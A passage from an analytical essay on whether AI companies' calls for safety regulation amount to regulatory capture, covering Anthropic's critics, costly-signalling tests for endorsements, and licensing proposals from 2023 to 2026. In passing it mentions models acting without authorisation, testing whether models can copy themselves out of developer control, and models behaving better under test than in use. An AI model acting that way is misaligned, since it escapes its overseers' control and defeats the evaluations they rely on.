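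Ellen's best evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its job board offered roles "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. The listings at leading AI companies included jobs in product engineering, prompt writing and IT support, and the board described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company". When Ellen complained, 80,000 Hours removed one listing and kept most of the others. The episode shows how a reputation for safety can steer well-meaning people into commercial work, but it doesn't show how many people took such jobs.

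Ellen also argued that techniques for inspecting and aligning models can make them easier to turn into products, so a safety team may speed up the business even if nobody uses it for publicity. The MT-Bench result gives this some support, since what developers measured as alignment with human preferences turned out to be hard to distinguish from capability.

80,000 Hours replied that a job at a leading AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Others raised the more basic objection that if a careful researcher turns down the job, the company will hire someone a little less skilled and much less worried. They argued that the company will keep advertising its safety work while its staff gradually take the danger less seriously.

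That seems right about one person's decision, but Ellen was asking what would happen if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs. The companies could probably replace any single researcher, but they would have more trouble replacing the endorsement of the people best known for worrying about AI. On the legitimation view, that endorsement is the real benefit to the companies.

The third step is also disputable. 80,000 Hours had suggested that moving faster might keep less cautious projects from entering the field. Ellen responded by asking whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. Whether a careful leader deters rivals or provokes them is an empirical question, and a careful company could even slow the race if competitors copied its precautions more than its speed.

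### Whether safety researchers should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, has made the most prominent version of Ellen's argument. In January 2026 he said many leaders of AI companies shared his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling this "motivated cognition", in which people suppress thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are. He said he had done it himself for years.

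Bengio told the United Nations Security Council in September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then plead that they are locked in a race (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman and Amodei spoke at the same meeting, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his.

Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) published *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He told those who truly put safety first that "it is time for you to leave". He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He also rejected a claim he attributed to each American company: that it must get there first because only it would use the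 technology morally.

Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he was struck by what Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told *Time* about his former colleagues. Coxon said many had accepted that the race would happen, so they concentrated on their work and tried to make their own part of it safe. Inside a company, legitimation might look like sincere people doing careful work on a project they think has a decent chance of going disastrously wrong.

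Bengio has an interest here too. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it when he wrote that it lacked time and people like his readers. If a company's interests are a reason to examine its arguments for safety rules closely, the same applies to Bengio's argument for quitting.

Joe Benton also left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026, to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company, even one with the best intentions, to invest too little in safety.

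The best evidence for staying at an AI company is a letter from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. People who had already resigned could not have signed as employees. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, and that the letter was part of the reason. But both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

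### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

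The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also made more specific charges against Anthropic, listed in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, has dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement combines both criticisms, but its backers stressed different ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) was mainly about the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) mentioned only the race in its headline. Anthropic could answer the criticism of its branding by describing itself more modestly, but to answer the criticism of the race it would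 have to change what it builds.

The signatories included Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher; Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the open-model platform Hugging Face; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement's accusation that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" probably made it easier for them to sign together, because the phrase can mean either rules that shut out competitors or rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. Verdon could sign with the first meaning in mind and Soares with the second. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence for any one charge. Some signatories also have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

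The signatories singled out Anthropic because, in their words, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They also did not claim that it was the most dangerous developer. Benton thought its incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, though partly through luck. The drawback of choosing targets this way is that if critics punish only hypocrisy, the safest course for a company is to stop talking about safety, because a developer that promises nothing cannot be a hypocrite.

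The statement did not stop the share sale. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and by then Anthropic had raised over $81 billion in the largest such sale on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). That fits the claim that a reputation for care attracts capital, but Anthropic's product was also selling very well, and the total does not show how much each contributed.

On the day of the sale, Soares published his own criticism, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under the name So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it could ever be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he insisted that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thought Anthropic was failing to do this, and complained that when an interviewer asked Amodei whether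 he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

This demand makes the legitimation charge easier to test, because critics might otherwise count both good and bad safety work against a company. If the charge is right, we would expect a careful developer to keep pace with its rivals even when its own warnings give it reason to wait. We would also expect its employees and investors to cite its caution as a reason for joining or funding it, and its rivals to speed up when it releases strong new models. But if its leaders use the trust they have earned to win binding limits on everyone, including themselves, then their reputation is helping to slow the race. The bills a company supports, and what it gives up to get them passed, are better evidence than a speech at the Security Council, because a chief executive gives up very little by making one.

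## The case that safety rules restrain the companies that ask for them

People who defend safety rules do not have to defend the companies that back them. Their simplest argument is that a rule should be judged by its effects, whoever wanted it. Kahn, who compared AI companies to restaurants, admitted that food-safety rules are probably easier on big chains, which can spread the cost and have political connections that a family restaurant lacks, but he still thought the public was better off with the rules. He also repeated a favourite quip of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that running a San Francisco sandwich shop means obeying more rules than running OpenAI or Anthropic does. California's 2025 law has made this less true, but Kahn thought it still held at the federal level.

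### Judging a rule apart from its backers

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model partly supports this argument, because the bootleggers' profits don't make a Sunday closing law less effective. Yandle also cited Peltzman's view that no interest group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands and so serve at least some part of the public.

But interested backers also shape a rule's details, and they can change who pays for it without changing its public purpose. In Yandle's example, court decisions and regulations in the early 1990s barred loggers from more than five million acres of American federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. Competitors of the timber company Weyerhaeuser that relied on federal timber bore most of the cost. Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres, and it hired wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat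 on other people's land. Lumber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81 percent from the year before, to $86.6 million.

Yandle listed some clues that interested parties have influenced a rule. One is a clause that prescribes a technology instead of a result, and another is a clause that is more lenient toward existing firms than new ones. In AI, a rule might require a model to withstand certain attacks, which leaves a newcomer free to find a cheap way of doing it. A rule that instead requires a particular kind of filter favours companies that already run one. A backer's motives are therefore a poor reason to reject a rule, though they do justify reading some of its clauses more carefully.

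The argument also assumes that outsiders can tell what a rule would do. Legislators get many of their facts about frontier models from the companies, so the companies' motives do matter when legislators decide how far to trust those facts. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, thinks public fear means chief executives can no longer oppose every rule. Their next best move, she said, is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". If she is right, the likely result is what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, a flawed rule that is still worth having.

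### Rules that bind only the largest developers

Some defenders argue that the right rules would hurt the companies asking for them. Amodei made this case on X on 15 August 2026, in reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few chosen companies through regulation or distribute it widely.

Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on computing, and few can afford to. Open-weight models help somewhat, but people still need chips to run them, so power shifts to whoever has the most chips, who are roughly the same frontier developers and perhaps the hardware makers. If that is right, leaving AI unregulated will not spread power very widely. Amodei thinks fair institutions can do better, and compared them to courts, which may feel stuffy and elitist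 but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that he also backed a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He mentioned exemptions for small firms, tougher tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a slowdown that would apply to the very best models but not to those catching up. He said the slowdown "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs".

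This is a better answer to the moat charge than an exemption for startups, because it would also spare a well-funded company that is six months behind. But Amodei was describing the version of the slowdown that Anthropic prefers. A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if he meant that no leader would lose ground to another. If he meant that the leaders would also keep their lead over everyone else, the slowdown would work rather like a moat.

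Anthropic had answered the same charge in October 2025, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the small-firm exemption in California's SB 53, and that damaging startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic can want thousands of startups to build products on Claude and still prefer that none of them train a rival to it.

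Scott Wiener's office announced CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, as part of SB 53. This provision is harder to explain as a moat. However, Frazier (2026) reported in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of complying. He would rather judge a law by their experience than by its text, which seems right.

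### The accusation as a lobbying tool

In November 2023 the technology journalist Casey Newton addressed the charge in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and governments were meeting at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Newton thought regulators were so far treating the industry gently and on its own terms. Many people in the industry, and some academics, soon told him they disagreed.

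He explained their view with an analogy he called "entirely too glib". Suppose someone has just invented the hammer, and worried people want every buyer to get a licence. The hammer makers reply that it is better to let anyone buy one, make assault a crime and pay for police. Most people don't hit each other with hammers, and the system more or less works. Newton's critics also called the computing threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, an arbitrary limit on progress. One of them, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, was a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

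Newton argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and pointed out that even challengers were asking governments to intervene. A challenger has no lead to protect, though a rich one might hope the rules would shield it from competitors too. Punishing people afterwards works well enough for assault with a hammer, but it would be little comfort after an attack that killed thousands.

Some of those who make the charge of regulatory capture are very large companies. In 2025, a spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had an interest in the dispute, because Anthropic was publicly supporting export controls on advanced American chips. Investors made the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024, calling it a moat for the market leaders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's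 AI regulation bill* noted that no Big Tech company had publicly backed the bill, and that two of the investors leading the campaign against it owned stakes in OpenAI.

Sacks has applied the charge of regulatory capture to very different rules. He used it in 2025 against the spread of state laws and again in August 2026 against the idea of any federal AI agency. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on a single day around the start of December, the heads of several leading developers called for strict limits on their own industry. Amodei proposed that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory audits and suggested that governments should be able to block training or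 releases. Sacks called that regulatory capture too. Some of these rules might deserve the label, but applying it to all of them ignores the difference between rules that exempt small firms and rules that don't.

This argument can contradict the defenders' first one. If a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule bad, then Nvidia's interest in defeating one does not make its criticism false. Defenders of Anthropic have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" in 2025, is a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that had invested in it (Fortune (2025)).

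### Advocates who want more than the companies offer

Many of the people asking for AI rules want much stricter ones than the companies have proposed. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to US Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They wanted binding safety standards from "the government, not AI companies", and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states add stricter rules, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

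Senator Bernie Sanders went further, announcing legislation on 3 September to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and renewing his call for a pause on advanced development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill he and his allies unveiled later that month would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). When Amodei proposed a law to slow development, safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

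In January, Shakeel Hashim made a similar complaint in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei expected immensely powerful AI within a year or two, but wanted to start with transparency laws and move to binding rules later. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. Hashim thought such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as an attempt to shape regulation in his favour.

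These advocates make it hard to argue that the leading companies invented the demand for AI rules. A ban on superintelligence would destroy the business plan of any company trying to build it. But the bootleggers-and-Baptists model is compatible with sincere Baptists. Yandle claimed that they seldom win alone, so he would expect Congress to pass something close to what the companies want and leave the Sanders bill in committee.

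### The race to the top

Anthropic defends its existence mainly by arguing that it can start what it calls a "race to the top". In his September essay, Amodei described the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. A company that adopts a precaution and stays in business also makes it harder for rivals to argue that the precaution is unaffordable, and some of them copy it. Legislators can then point to a working example when they require it of everyone, and the companies that already comply have less reason to object.

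When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety framework in February, it assessed how well the framework had worked. It had published the first version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring frontier developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic also reported that it had built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and had put the surrounding safeguards in place at "reasonable costs".

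The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's example contributed, because governments were also pressing companies for frameworks. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit. Anthropic is the only source for the claim about costs, and it gave no figure.

A more serious problem arises when safety gets expensive. Anthropic concluded that the stricter safeguards it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". So it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't keep. But it warns that other companies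 could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A single company can therefore show that some precautions put little burden on it. It can't easily show this for precautions that would make it lose its lead, which are the ones that most need to be required by law. Amodei's latest attempt is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic and ask governments to require the same of its competitors. This is at least a clear test of the theory, because anyone can check whether the other companies follow.

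### When support counts as evidence of sincerity

An AI company has an obvious reason to say it wants regulation, whether or not it does. Political scientists have studied this problem in diplomacy. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the premise that people cannot credibly reveal what they know or intend when others can see a reason for them to misrepresent it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies a related idea to AI companies and calls one part of it "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

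The usual solution is a costly signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines this as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to follow through. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money in advance on testing facilities. It can also accept continuing costs, such as regular verification, or invest in something that may recoup its cost later, such as models that are easier to interpret.

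For endorsements of a bill, the test is that support counts as evidence of sincerity only where it costs the supporter something. Let *R* be what a company's reputation gains from the endorsement, and *p* the amount by which the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing. The rule would cost the company *C* and bring it *M* by hurting its rivals. A company that cares only about profit expects to gain:

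*R* + *p*(*M* − *C*)

A company that also values the added safety, at an amount *S*, expects to gain:

*R* + *p*(*M* + *S* − *C*)

The endorsement tells us something only if the first sum is negative and the second is positive.

Imagine a bill that makes a developer wait 60 days before releasing any model that is better than everything on the market. It would cost the leading developer $500 million in sales, and its only effect on rivals would be to help them catch up, so *M* is at most zero. Suppose the leader's endorsement is worth $20 million to its reputation and raises the bill's chances by 10 percentage points. The expected cost is $50 million, so a company that cared only about profit would lose $30 million by endorsing the bill. The endorsement passes the test because it would make sense only if the leader valued the added safety at more than $300 million.

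Now suppose a bill requires every large developer to publish a safety framework. The same company already publishes one, and complying would cost it $1 million. Endorsing the bill would gain it $19.9 million even if it cared nothing about safety, so the endorsement fails the test. Its support for the 60-day wait would also fail if that bill had no chance of passing, because the company would gain the reputation without paying the cost.

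Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks more like the second case. Amodei told KQED that the transparency the bill required was "something that Anthropic actually already does". The law does make it harder for the company to stop, but that is probably a small burden. Failing the test is not evidence of bad faith, since a sincere company would also support an easy rule.

Liability is harder than licensing for companies to turn to their advantage. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* concedes that licensing might favour established companies, and gives liability as one reason the industry fought SB 1047 so hard. Yandle explained that industries tend to prefer detailed statutes to lawsuits because judges are unpredictable and firms cannot build a cartel around their decisions.

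Commercial sacrifices can count as evidence too. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. Anthropic arguably missed the chance to launch before ChatGPT. That was a large sacrifice in hindsight, but nobody at Anthropic could have known in 2022 how much ChatGPT would be worth.

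The test fails if a company's reputation gains enough from the endorsement. In the example of the 60-day wait, if that gain were worth $60 million instead of $20 million, even a company that cared only about profit would endorse the bill. A developer that sells itself as the careful one probably gains the most from looking careful, so outsiders should ask it for a larger sacrifice than its rivals. Outsiders also have to guess at most of these numbers.

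### What the defence predicts

If the defence is right, we would expect developers that ask for regulation to sometimes support rules they do not already meet, while the vote is still in doubt. They would also ask for the same things in private drafting sessions as in public, accept exemptions for their closest competitors as well as for tiny startups, and not try to remove liability in return for their support.

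If safety rules restrain the companies that ask for them, large companies and investors who call the rules regulatory capture should keep opposing them even after legislators exempt small firms. Precautions that one company adopts, including some that are expensive or delay products, should also spread to other companies and then into law.

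## Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

A licence is the clearest kind of regulatory moat, because a company that cannot get one cannot compete. Critics who suspect AI developers of wanting protection therefore tend to start with Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the most capable AI should be licensed.

### What the 2023 proposals would have covered

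Senator Lindsey Graham said that people can't just decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records the details he gave when another senator asked what he would do if he were in charge. He would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves out of their developer's control, and independent experts would check the results. He did not think the models of the time needed these rules, but wanted them for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

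Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing as one of several ways to make developers meet safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, published an outline for a law. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, reproduces it in full as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

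| Proposal | What would need a licence | Who would grant it | Who would be outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Any effort above a set level of capability, or of computing if that proved easier to define | A new federal agency | Startups, researchers and open-source projects with less capable models, under lighter rules |
| Anderljung and colleagues | The release of frontier models, and possibly their development | A government regulator | Specialised models, even dangerous ones, and general models well behind the frontier |
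| Blumenthal and Hawley | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses like facial recognition | An independent oversight body | Nobody on grounds of size |

Altman's version of licensing is hard to describe as an attack on small companies. He told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, agreed and called this danger regulatory capture. Marcus feared rules that resembled greenwashing and did little except keep out "the little players". He still supported licensing, and told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious in person.

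The exemptions do not settle what happens when a challenger grows. Altman suggested requiring a licence for any model that could help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. Any company that caught up with OpenAI would eventually need one. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman said that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in that but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

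The big companies disagreed about how to regulate AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, although she accepted that some tools might need a licence. But OpenAI was well placed to shape an agency if Congress created one. When Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run it, Altman offered to send recommendations.

*Frontier AI Regulation* also had industry authors, with seven of the 24 listing an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper states that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of influence over the agenda. Yet the paper concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to argue. It also warned against overregulation and acknowledged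 that its definition of frontier AI was too vague to put into law. The definition covers models that *could* prove dangerous, so a developer might need permission before anyone knew whether its model was a threat.

The Blumenthal–Hawley outline had the most potential as a regulatory moat, since even a small company selling facial recognition would have needed a licence. It was also the least favourable to large companies. Licensed developers would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. People harmed by AI could have sued, so an incumbent seeking protection from competitors would presumably have wanted the licensing requirement without this liability. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff were meant to prevent regulatory capture.

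### How drug approval works, and what AI lacks

Marcus suggested a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether this approach would work for AI. Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the FDA and co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, so he is unlikely to be naive about regulators.

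Drug approval works roughly like this:

1. A company tests a new molecule on animals.
2. It then tests the drug on people, first for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and then for safety and effectiveness in patients.
3. It sends the regulator a huge file of results and may not sell the drug until the regulator agrees.
4. After approval, the regulator can demand more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

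The key feature is the combination of compulsory tests and a veto. The regulator is usually harder to satisfy than the company would be, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost comes from the trials, not the regulator's decision. Companies also behave well because they will seek approval for other drugs later, and a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. This incentive is good for safety, but it favours companies the regulator already knows.

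AI lacks much of what makes drug licensing work. A drug is a single molecule, the same in every pill. But developers and their customers keep retraining AI models and connecting them to new tools, any of which can change how dangerous a model is. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new licence.

Doctors also know most of what can go wrong with a drug. They can measure liver damage, and with thousands of patients they can estimate how often it happens. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there aren't thousands of cases to observe. Developers pay red-teamers to attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, but red-teamers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, none of which included a bad enough fall in house prices. A model might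 also behave better during a test than in use.

Unlike a failed drug, an AI model can be dangerous even if its developer never releases it, because someone can steal it. A licence for release may therefore come too late, so there is a safety case for licensing training as well. Licensing training would create a stronger moat, because a newcomer would need the government's permission before it had anything to show investors.

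Regulators also have to check whether companies did the tests. Even the FDA struggles with this. Drug companies committed to 85 follow-up studies of medicines approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has no workforce of examiners close to that size.

Koonin doubts that an agency could find everyone it was supposed to regulate. He argues that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. A company that disliked its regulators could also move abroad or publish its model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful, because the largest training runs use so much computing that data-centre operators might notice them. Both views could be right, since Koonin's example is much smaller than a frontier model. In that case, an agency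 could reliably police only the biggest developers, and the burden would fall mainly on them.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect, though they say there is no proof, that drug approval works partly because a manageable number of companies make drugs, and that it may depend on something like an oligopoly. If they are right, an AI licensing agency's job would be easier with few competitors in the market, even if no company lobbied it. Altman mentioned this benefit to Booker, and it gives honest officials a reason to tolerate concentration.

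Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, were harsher about licensing. In Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they explain that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to set up. At worst, it would burden developers with little money the most, obstruct useful safety research and give a few rich companies more of the market. But they found many of the same problems with disclosure, registration and audits, so a lighter rule wouldn't necessarily avoid them.

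Licensing also faces constitutional obstacles. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. They don't think this rules out regulation. Administrative law would also limit what a licensing agency could do.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs already on sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. The weakness of this plan, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that regulators might learn some lessons from catastrophes.

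### What happened to the idea

By May 2025 Altman had changed his message to the Senate and, according to Fortune (2025), wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The change is awkward both for critics who think he wanted licensing to protect OpenAI and for defenders who think he wanted it for safety, since he stopped pressing for it surprisingly easily. Politics probably explains part of it, as President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI order that January and promised lighter regulation.

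In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets frontier developers voluntarily share their models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Koonin reports that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. His administration was divided on this, and senior economic advisers had argued that companies should release frontier models only after showing that the models were safe. Congress could still pass a law requiring licences.

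Dario Amodei asked for more in the same month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to cars, drugs and aeroplanes, and proposes a regulator based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outsiders would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, much as Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020.

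Amodei also wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where fixed requirements that matter little can take up nearly all of the compliance work. He thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had proved the risks were real.

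Altman in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 each asked for strict rules when his company arguably had the strongest model. The moat argument predicts this timing, but the company with the strongest model is also likely to be the first to see what that model can do, so the timing is weak evidence of motive.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. Under the framework, which covers only developers above certain thresholds of computing and money, nobody needs a certificate to release a model. An agency would read the developer's safety reports and the independent evaluation, and could act if:

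- the developer had not completed or published them;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with several ways to limit them. For example, the agency might have to go to court each time, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. Legislators could also forbid it to act on its own judgment of the risk. That would guard against political favouritism, but the agency would be unable to act if an evaluator missed something.

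Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks made his remark about a "DMV for AI" two months later. The framework does not require an official's approval before a model is released, though the remark would be a fair description of a system that did.

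Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that summer. Its certification could turn into licensing without a law. If a developer that fails can still release its model and customers don't mind, the certificate is only a seal of approval. But if cloud companies and large customers refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it, a newcomer needs it as much as it would need a licence. The people who write the standards could then keep competitors out, so it would matter a great deal who sat on the board.

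The idea went furthest in Congress in September 2026. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would override state AI laws. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests.

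Three and a half years after Altman's testimony, no American developer needs a federal licence to train or release a model.

### How much each design could shelter incumbents

The proposals contain three different powers, though public argument often treats "licensing" as one thing. The government might require permission before release, block a model after testing, or license the people who do the testing.

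Requiring permission before release has the most potential as a moat because models can't be released until the agency acts, and an agency that is short of staff will delay them. An incumbent can keep selling its last approved model in the meantime, but a newcomer has nothing to sell. If a review takes three months, a newcomer that spends $20 million a month must raise an extra $60 million before its first sale. Drug companies can tolerate long reviews partly because patents protect a new drug afterwards. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a three-month review could use up much of its commercial life.

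The effect can be reversed if the rule covers only the leading developers, because their challengers could keep releasing models while the leaders waited. The coverage threshold therefore matters more than whether the rule is called a licence.

A power to block a model after testing protects incumbents less than a requirement for approval before sale. If the agency does nothing, the model goes on sale, so a newcomer can start earning money. Large companies keep some advantage because they can afford a court case and survive losing one product. Investors may also hesitate to back a startup whose only model the government could withdraw. The drawback is that a dangerous model may cause harm before the agency acts.

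Open-weight models don't fit this design well, because the agency could stop them only before release. A law that relied on blocking could therefore end up requiring only open developers to get permission.

Licensing evaluators can hurt competition even though developers themselves need no permission. If every covered developer must hire a licensed evaluator and the agency licenses only five, developers will again have to wait, this time for a private evaluator. The largest developers could book evaluators months ahead and pay more. The existing evaluators would also be shielded from competition and have a reason to want strict entry requirements. The government could prevent most of this by licensing more evaluators or doing some of the testing itself. Permission before release seems the most dangerous to competition, and a power to block the least, as long as there are enough evaluators.

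### What would settle the dispute

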